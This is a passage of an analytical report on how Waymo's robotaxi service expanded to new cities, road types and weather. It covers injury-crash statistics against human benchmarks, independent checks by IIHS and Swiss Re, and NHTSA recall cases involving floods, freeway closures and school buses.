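Shared opening dates suggest that the date depends on more than the readiness of each city's streets. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando opened to the public on the same day, and so did Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Separate assurance programmes are unlikely to have finished together in four cities and then again in three. Waymo probably holds some cities back until others are ready, or picks a date that suits its marketing and operations. If so, the interval before opening may overstate the time spent on assurance in the city that was ready first.

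Permits also affected some launch dates. Aere (2026) reports in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that Waymo had its final approval for San Diego by August 21. California's second regulator had granted it a week earlier, only 18 days before the first public rides, so the cars may have been ready long before.

Vehicle supply is another constraint. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* reports about 300 of the new Ojai vans in commercial service, with launches in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego still to come. Herger reports that Las Vegas was the first city with a mainly Ojai fleet. These launches therefore combined a new city with a recent vehicle and a newer generation of the driving system. Waymo could do much of the vehicle work once for all of them, so each city's share of the work cannot be inferred from its opening date.

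The driverless stage in Denver was much too short to prove safety by itself. Chuang reports a couple of dozen vehicles there in August. If 24 of them each drove 150 miles a day for seven weeks, which is a guess, they covered about 176,000 miles. By the zero-failure rule, driving that far without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate was below one per 59,000 miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

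Months of supervised driving came before that, but not enough to close the gap in evidence on serious injuries or deaths. The case for opening Denver must therefore rest mostly on evidence from other cities and from simulation. That alone doesn't suggest the decision was careless, but a short interval is only as reassuring as the argument that the earlier evidence applies to the new city. Waymo has not published that argument for any city.

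### Freeways and snow took much longer

Adding a kind of road or weather has taken Waymo much longer than adding a city. It began driverless freeway tests with employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and opened freeway trips to the public 22 months later, in November 2025. The same stage took about two months in Miami. The full difference is larger, because Google's engineers had been testing on freeways with a person at the wheel since the project began in 2009.

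Once Waymo had freeways working, it could add them in another city much faster. Quartz's report on the freeway suspension lists freeway routes in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May 2026. Miami had opened to the public only in January, so it gained freeways within four months. This is some of the best public evidence that work on a new axis carries over between cities.

It does not carry over automatically, however. In August, six months after the first public rides in Dallas, Waymo was about to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before offering freeway trips to riders. The nationwide suspension of freeway trips in May probably explains some of the delay. But Waymo evidently did not consider its approvals for Dallas streets and Phoenix freeways enough to approve Dallas freeways.

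Snow has taken even longer. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps: study the kinds of snow and ice, design ways to handle them, validate the result, and expand with rules about when the cars may operate. It reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow over several years, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The new vehicles have heated, self-cleaning sensors. The software is designed to distinguish snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and to adjust speed and braking when the tyres have less grip.

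Even 90,000 snowy miles would be less than 6% of the 1.6 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for reported crashes, the most common event they considered. Waymo makes up for the shortage with tests on closed tracks, where it can make a car lose traction on purpose, and with simulation, which it can run in any season.

Companies have little control over the weather during testing. Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that driverless rides in Denver were due about ten months after Waymo arrived, but the winter in between brought little snow. Metzger reported separately that it was the city's hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo kept to its schedule and told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would help the whole fleet (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*).

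This is reasonable for snowflakes on a sensor, which are much the same everywhere, but less convincing for how a city deals with snow. PhillyVoice reports that Waymo was studying how each city responds, including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport. In Denver, Waymo has to learn which streets the ploughs reach late and where they leave a ridge across a lane, and snow in Michigan provides little evidence about that. It therefore has to repeat some of the work on snow in each city.

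Waymo announced its expansion to Las Vegas, San Diego and Detroit together, according to KTNV's *Waymo expands robotaxi services to Las Vegas*, which allows a rough comparison. Las Vegas and San Diego had public riders by mid-September 2026. In Detroit, driverless testing had only just begun in early October, according to Kast and Grainer's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026). Winter is an obvious reason for the difference, though Waymo may have given Detroit a lower priority. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the coming season there as one of the industry's toughest tests.

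Minneapolis is following a similar timeline. Waymo began driving there in November 2025, according to its announcement at the time, and was not yet carrying the public there when it opened its Las Vegas service ten months later.

### Three companies on the same streets

Las Vegas is a useful check because three companies have brought robotaxis there in different ways. If the city itself determined how much work was needed, the companies should have taken similar amounts of time.

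Zoox, which Amazon owns, began testing on public streets in Las Vegas in 2023. *Zoox opens its Las Vegas robotaxi service to the public* describes tests that started on a one-mile loop and expanded to the Strip and some nearby roads. The service opened to the public in September 2025, more than two years after testing began. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025) notes that the company had moved more slowly than its rivals. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox had to show both that an entirely new vehicle was safe and that it could drive in Las Vegas.

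Motional took a third route, opening supervised rides to the public through Uber in March 2026 after more than 130,000 public rides in earlier services (Major, *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). The supervised phase alone lasted almost nine months, until the service went driverless on December 2 (Focal News, *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, 2026).

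Waymo took less than ten weeks to go from its first driverless operation in Las Vegas to its first public riders there. It arrived with far more driverless experience than either rival, so the comparison is consistent with the idea that evidence from other cities reduces the work in a new one. The companies also differ in vehicles, money, service area and willingness to take risks, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Still, the three cases make it unlikely that a city requires the same amount of assurance work from every company.

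Tesla relies on cameras alone, which WJR describes as a way to make large fleets cheaper, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that its robotaxis would reach half the country by the end of 2025. In November of that year, Tesla was still running a trial in Austin with safety operators on board, as *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch* reports.

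A company can quickly extend a supervised system over a very wide area because the person in the car provides much of the assurance. The work that a wider ODD requires becomes visible only when the company wants to remove that person. A map of where Tesla's cars can drive under supervision is therefore a poor guide to how much work it would take to assure driverless service there.

### Why nobody can calculate a price per city

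Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. Alphabet, its parent company, reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a group of businesses that lost about $4.4 billion in 2024. Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars in May 2026, according to Alvarez.

The cost of assurance per city can't be found by dividing the latest funding round by the 15 cities, which gives just over $1 billion each. The money also pays for vehicles, depots, charging, computing, customer support and research, and for cities that haven't opened yet. The work of remote staff is also hard to classify. An assistant who helps a car that can't handle a situation on its own is running the service, but the record of that call may later be evidence of a gap in the ODD.

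A rough calculation suggests that local test driving is a small part of this spending. If Waymo ran 24 supervised cars in Denver for 16 hours a day on 300 days, and each hour of a specialist's time cost $40, the driving would take about 115,000 hours and cost $4.6 million, or 0.03% of the February funding round. Every input except the funding is an assumption, and the true cost could easily be several times larger. The estimate also leaves out the engineers who study the recordings, build the scenarios and debate the results, and they may cost more than the driving.

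Even Waymo might struggle to work out how much it cost to expand to Denver. If engineers improve ice detection for Denver and the company then uses it in Detroit and Minneapolis, it could charge all the work to Denver or divide it among the three cities, but either choice would be arbitrary. A better measure would be the extra cost of including Denver, which is Waymo's total spending minus what it would have spent without that city. To estimate this, the company would have to record the staff hours, new tests and local fixes that each city required before launch, and no robotaxi company publishes such records.

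## Crash records: whether safety carries over between cities

Waymo now starts service in new cities quickly because it relies on evidence from earlier ones, and crash records are the best public way to check whether that evidence carries over. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

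These records measure assurance effort in miles, which is misleading. The cars would drive most of those miles anyway to carry passengers, so the evidence is largely a by-product of the service. The mileage also leaves out the work of building a fair comparison with human drivers, which researchers have to repeat for each city.

### The record in five cities

Waymo publishes miles and crash rates for each city on its safety data page. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, in any vehicle or on foot, whoever was at fault. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published figures with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

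| City | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

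The upper end of each interval is well below the human rate, so the reduction in injury crashes is statistically clear in all five cities. The same is true of crashes that set off an airbag, which were 77% to 92% less frequent.

The results for serious injuries and deaths are less complete. Waymo had three such crashes across the five cities, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while human drivers would have had about 58. Atlanta had none, but human drivers would have had only about two there, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 15% chance of having none. Austin's result is borderline, with none against an expected 3.6. The results for two types of airbag crash are also unclear across all cities combined: head-on collisions (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30).

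Waymo's crash rates are better evidence of whether safety carries over between cities than the percentage reductions are. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. Chance could explain the differences among Waymo's five rates. If the true rate were the same everywhere, differences at least this large would appear about 18% of the time.

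That is encouraging, but five cities are too few to show how much the true rates vary. The data fit anything from no variation to about 40%. In the partial pooling model described earlier, variation of 20% would make the old cities' record as informative as about 37 million miles of driving in a new city, and variation of 40% would reduce that to about 9 million. None of the five cities gets much snow, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rates would hold in Denver in January.

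Minor crashes seem to vary more between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 crashes of all severities that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Estimated crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin.

The Austin rate is almost certainly too high. Jang divided recent miles among the cities by their shares of all miles to date, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period. Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove about 5 million miles there in the first three months of 2026 alone. The gap between San Francisco, with 254 reports, and Phoenix, with 134, is harder to attribute to errors in the mileage estimates, because the two fleets drove similar distances in those three months.

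Jang also left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model that gave every city the same rate did far worse than models that let the rates differ. But adding a measure of how similar the cities are, based on their roads, population and human crash records, did not improve the predictions. Phoenix and Austin were the most similar pair by that measure, yet they had the lowest and highest estimated crash rates. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show that such a measure helps, even if it were exactly right.

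The model's predictions were very uncertain for a city with no crash record of its own. The 95% interval for Miami ran from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles, which is far too wide to support a decision to start service there.

### How the comparison works

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires from companies that operate automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from state police records and estimates of the miles people drive. The two sources differ in ways that could easily produce a false result, so Waymo makes several adjustments.

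The first concerns what to count. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the miles all vehicles drive would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, which police records would also leave out.

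The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never record 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the one in Los Angeles would be 49% instead of 65%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, so one national figure may not suit every city. It doesn't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

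The third adjustment to the human benchmark is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.4, the average human drivers would have with the same mix. Waymo does this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile. When it introduced the method in 2024, the benchmarks rose by 18% to 29%, according to its release notes (Waymo (2025)).

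Crash rates also vary by time of day, but the main safety page can't adjust for this because its mileage data are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added commercial traffic data for four counties and found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

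Adjusting for both place and time raised the human benchmarks by 41% to 71%. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than these benchmarks (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

### A new benchmark for every city and road type

The human benchmark affects the result about as much as Waymo's driving does. If Waymo compared its San Francisco record with Phoenix's human drivers, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%. Human drivers' records differ even more between cities for fatal crashes. Waymo studied the 50 largest US urban areas and found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston.

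A company that enters a new city therefore needs a new benchmark before anyone can judge its record there. For Austin, Waymo built one from Texas crash and mileage data. Building a benchmark adds work when an ODD widens, though probably little compared with testing, and much of the method can be reused in other cities. Waymo doesn't publish how many staff hours the work takes.

A benchmark's accuracy depends on how complete the local police records are. In 2025, Waymo stopped displaying comparisons of police-reported crashes on its main page, partly because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Leaving out these crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are, so the robotaxis' advantage looks smaller.

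Freeways need their own benchmark too, because the fatal crash rate on surface streets across the 50 urban areas was 2.3 times the freeway rate. Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmark and says its own freeway mileage is limited, but it doesn't say whether the 271.3 million total includes any. If it does, the comparison slightly favours Waymo. For example, if 10% of the miles were on freeways and no injury crashes happened there, the reduction on surface streets would be 80% instead of 82%.

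That would hardly change today's result, but it would matter more as freeway service grows. The larger gap is that Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers on freeways, so nobody outside the company can yet say how its cars compare there.

### How long a new city takes to show a result

The published crash rates make it possible to estimate how far a fleet has to drive in a new city before its record could show that it is safer than human drivers. A reasonable standard is an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the fleet's crash rate falls below the human benchmark.

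Suppose the fleet really has 80% fewer crashes than people. It then has to drive far enough for human drivers to have had about 7.2 crashes. Over that distance it would average 1.4 crashes, and it would meet the standard if it had no more than two. If the true reduction is 50%, the distance has to be long enough for about 25 human crashes. Dividing these numbers by the human crash rate gives the miles:

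| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | To detect 80% fewer | To detect 50% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.9 million miles | 6.6 million miles |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 4.5 million miles | 15 million miles |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 34 million miles | 120 million miles |
| Death | 0.011 | 660 million miles | 2.3 billion miles |

The first three human rates are Waymo's averages for its five cities, and the last is the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The table's distances are calculated as if these rates were exact. They are longer than the distances from the zero-failure rule, mainly because they allow for the crashes that even a much safer fleet will have.

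A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 150 miles a day would need about four months to cover 1.9 million miles. That is roughly twice as long as Waymo's recent driverless stages before public service. At the current pace, then, the crash record in a new city can't show even a large reduction in injuries until after the public has started riding.

Reductions in more serious outcomes take much longer to show. Waymo's cars drove about 3.2 million miles in Atlanta from the end of March to the end of June 2026. At that pace, they would need almost two more years to show an 80% reduction in serious injuries there, and about 50 years to reach the 660 million miles needed to show the same reduction in deaths. All five cities together added about 51 million miles in the same three months, so the combined fleet could reach that total in about two years. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough for a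 meaningful comparison of deaths, and it includes them in the "serious injury or worse" category.

The distance needed to detect a drop in crashes also depends on how safe the local drivers are. Detecting an 80% reduction in injury crashes would take 1.1 million miles in San Francisco but 3.7 million in Phoenix.

Beating human drivers is also a weak test of whether safety has carried over. In most of the five cities, Waymo's cars could have three times their usual injury rate, or about two crashes per million miles, and still look much safer than people. A stricter test would compare Waymo's record in a new city with its record elsewhere. Detecting a doubling of the usual rate would take about 17 million miles, twice what the cars have driven in Atlanta.

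### Independent checks and their limits

Waymo produces the analysis itself, which is the most obvious objection to it. The company replies that the method has passed peer review and that anyone can reproduce the results from public crash reports and downloadable files.

In a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, outside researchers compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than people did. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

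The results for individual cities agree much less with Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis finds the largest reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Gaps in California's records can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is in the same state, but police practice could differ between the two cities. The studies also cover different years and count different crashes, and Waymo's cars may be better at avoiding injuries than minor damage. The correction for unreported injuries doesn't explain the gap, since Waymo's figure for San Francisco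 would still be 85% without it. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in San Francisco is good, but the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

IIHS also depends on Waymo for mileage, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues coded the crash reports by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

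Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the reports instead, and compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Among crashes of all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024, the share that involved only one vehicle was roughly a fifth to a half of the share among human drivers' crashes. Comparing shares can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. The method also relies on the companies' own descriptions. Of 26 crashes in which the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, the language model identified only seven from the text.

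In Jang's study, about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good defense of the overall finding, but the injury figure still partly reflects how often the cars travel empty.

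### What the average driver leaves out

Streetsblog USA calls the average human driver a "way too low" bar, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The nearest available alternative is a comparison with newer cars. Insurance researchers at Swiss Re made one with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, and found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Comparing Waymo with newer cars therefore changed the result little, though a comparison with careful drivers could change it more.

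Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash rates reflect the performance of the cars and the remote assistants together. This combined performance is what matters to a pedestrian, but the crash rates could miss problems caused by expansion. If cars in a new city needed help twice as often and the assistants prevented every resulting crash, the crash rate wouldn't change. It also wouldn't change if a stopped car delayed an ambulance without touching anything.

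### The newest cities are missing

Waymo compares only five cities, which is the most serious gap for judging expansion. At least six more had public service by the end of June 2026, including Miami, Dallas and Nashville. Waymo says it shows only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. That is a reasonable basis for withholding percentages, but the company could still publish the miles. Federal files already contain crash reports from several of the omitted cities, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the miles.

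For Atlanta, by contrast, Waymo published only the city's miles in 2025, because there were too few for a comparison. The first comparison came in Waymo's June 2026 update, a year after public rides began. If the other cities follow the same schedule, Waymo will have used its experience in each one to justify opening somewhere else before the evidence on that city arrives.

Phoenix was an extreme case. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 65,000 driverless miles there up to September 2020, on roads with limits of up to 45 mph and never in heavy rain or dust storms. Waymo opened the service to everyone the next month. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, so even a crash-free record would have given almost no evidence about injury risk. The 92 million miles driven since then suggest that opening the service was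 a sound decision.

Waymo describes the crash data as validation after deployment and argues that good results build confidence in the process it uses to approve new areas. Each city is then one trial of that process, however many miles the cars drive there. If success means fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the process has succeeded in all five cities with published results. Even if those cities were a random sample, five successes in five trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that the process fails in at most 45% of cities. Fifteen successes in fifteen trials would lower that limit to 18%. Mileage from the ten newer cities would therefore be better evidence of whether safety carries over than another 100 million miles in Phoenix.

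## Case reports: failures met as roads and weather widened

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stop for a flood. Hardly any of these failures caused a crash, so the injury statistics barely reflect them. The best record is the recall reports that a company must file with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it carries out a recall itself, either by updating the software or by limiting where and when the cars may drive.

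The dates in these reports show how long Waymo took to narrow its service after a failure and then to restore it. Days out of service are a rough measure of assurance effort, because they don't show how many engineers worked on a fix and may include time spent waiting for meetings or regulators.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going.

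The sensors had therefore worked. In ISO 21448's terms, the functional insufficiency was in how the car responded to deep water, and the triggering condition was deep water on a fast road. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, so the failure probably required both the deep water and the fast road. The report gives no cause, but the software may have balanced the risk of driving into the water against the risk of stopping in fast traffic, since most standing water is harmless and stopping for every puddle would also be dangerous.

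Waymo restricted the service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. The report describes the restriction as a change to the "approved scope of operation", which here means Waymo's own limits on its cars, not what a permit allows. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the report on May 6, and NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended report.

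Public rides in San Antonio had begun eight weeks before the flood. The recall covers systems from as early as March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for years in places that seldom flood, until the wider ODD exposed it. But Phoenix also has flash floods, so more driving in the earlier cities might eventually have exposed the same problem.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, as Knutsson reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By then it had tested driverless cars on freeways for 22 months. The first recorded failures came five months after the public launch.

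| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
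| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| Late July | Cars start returning to Bay Area freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
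| November 19 | Waymo files two new recalls |

The June recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 systems and the 13 events of April and May. Waymo said the car might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) quotes a passenger who posted that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from police.

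The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned roadworks in advance, and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a closure.

The exact date the service came back is unclear. Waymo's recall report dates the first freeway driving to June 25, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. The June driving may have been without public passengers, or in other cities.

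The fix did not prevent further failures. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows every lane. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around them, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

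The California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, calling the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that, according to the department, these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May failures. The order applies only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, which by then included Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). City-street service continued unchanged.

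One of the two recalls that followed covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the intersection recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished fixing that problem on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. At the end of November, the only remedy for the freeway problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

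At the start of December 2026, freeway riders therefore had no driverless service anywhere in the country and no date for its return. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV had set no timetable for its review. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury.

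The cars made much the same mistake each time, but for different reasons. In Phoenix they missed signs at a ramp, in May they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 moving patrol cars formed the closure. An engineer who lists "construction zone" as one triggering condition would count the first two together and miss the third. Waymo also broadened its description, from construction zones in June to closed lanes in November. The amount of work left therefore depends partly on how many kinds of closure there are, and nobody has published a list of them.

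Waymo has driven longest in Phoenix and the Bay Area, but years of experience on their streets did not prepare its cars for closures on their freeways. This is good evidence that a new road type can require as much unfamiliar work as a new city.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo's cars had driven in Austin without a human driver since March 2024, so school buses were not new to them in autumn 2025. The fault came from a software release dated August 20, 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the release's new method of predicting what other road users intended to do interacted with an older feature that moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while children were still boarding.

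This case nearly isolates the effect of a software change. The streets, the buses and the rule about them stayed the same, but a change to one part of the system undermined a safety claim about another. A safety case divided into modules should catch such a problem, but only if someone has recorded that the school bus claim depends on the predictions. The effect of the software can't be fully separated from that of the new school term, because the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, shortly after schools reopened. In Atlanta, where public rides began in June, this was also the service's first school term.

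Waymo's monitoring did catch this fault. The first known event was on September 22, and in October Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. They began installing a fix on November 5 and finished on November 17, eight weeks after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 systems. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025.

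That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The fault was known for only eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards covers most of one school year and the start of another. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, most incidents could still fall after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). To settle whether the fix worked, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. It asked Waymo for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked whether the cars handle school buses differently in different ODDs.

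At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigator's preliminary account, adds that the morning was clear and dry and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. An update to the car's driving software could prevent a mistake like this only if it changed when the car requests help or how it uses the answer.

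### Dark signals in San Francisco

Remote assistance was also the weak point in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo had by then carried paying passengers in the city for more than two years. Its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo said that so many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

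The danger here grew with the size of the fleet. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, if each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, about three assistants are busy on average. If a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the average rises to 40. A fleet of 80 cars would need only four in the same blackout, which a small staff could handle. So even if Waymo had driven safely through a blackout in its early years, it would have had no evidence about how a large fleet would manage one.

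An ODD of "all hours, all speeds, surface streets in San Francisco" includes a night when most of the traffic signals are off, but few people would think of that as a separate condition until it happened.

### New conditions or more miles?

The five problems in these cases involved school buses, dark signals, floods, freeway closures and hand signals. The freeway problem followed the addition of a new road type, and the flood problem followed expansion to a new city with different weather. The other three involved things the cars could have met on streets they had served for years, which suggests that widening the ODD was not the only source of trouble.

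Two of the five failures could have come from recent additions by chance. If those additions made up 10% of the driving, and problems occurred in proportion to miles, the chance of at least two coming from there would be 8%. If they made up 20%, it would be 26%. Waymo doesn't publish the actual share. The sample also leaves out failures that never led to a recall or a news story, and the case of the car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, which federal agencies are still investigating.

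Freeway failures recurred, so this count understates the evidence that road type matters. Waymo restricted or suspended freeway driving three times in eight months. Nothing comparable has happened on city streets, where its cars drive far more.

Growing mileage could explain much of the rest. Suppose a car meets some dangerous situation once per 40 million miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so the fleet would meet that situation about every 20 weeks. By spring 2026, the five cities in Waymo's crash data alone accounted for nearly 4 million miles a week, so the fleet would meet it about every ten weeks. Failures would become twice as frequent without any change to the ODD or the software. A heavy tail of rare situations would produce this pattern, with new problems still appearing after hundreds of millions of miles. NHTSA used similar reasoning about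 school buses. Given the mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency wrote that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high" (Brady, 2025).

The freeway failures came in clusters, with five events on one day in April and seven on one day in May, and more driving can't easily explain this. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so engineers learn little more from seven entries on one day than from one. The clustering also makes such failures more dangerous, because road workers may face several cars in succession before anyone at the company reacts.

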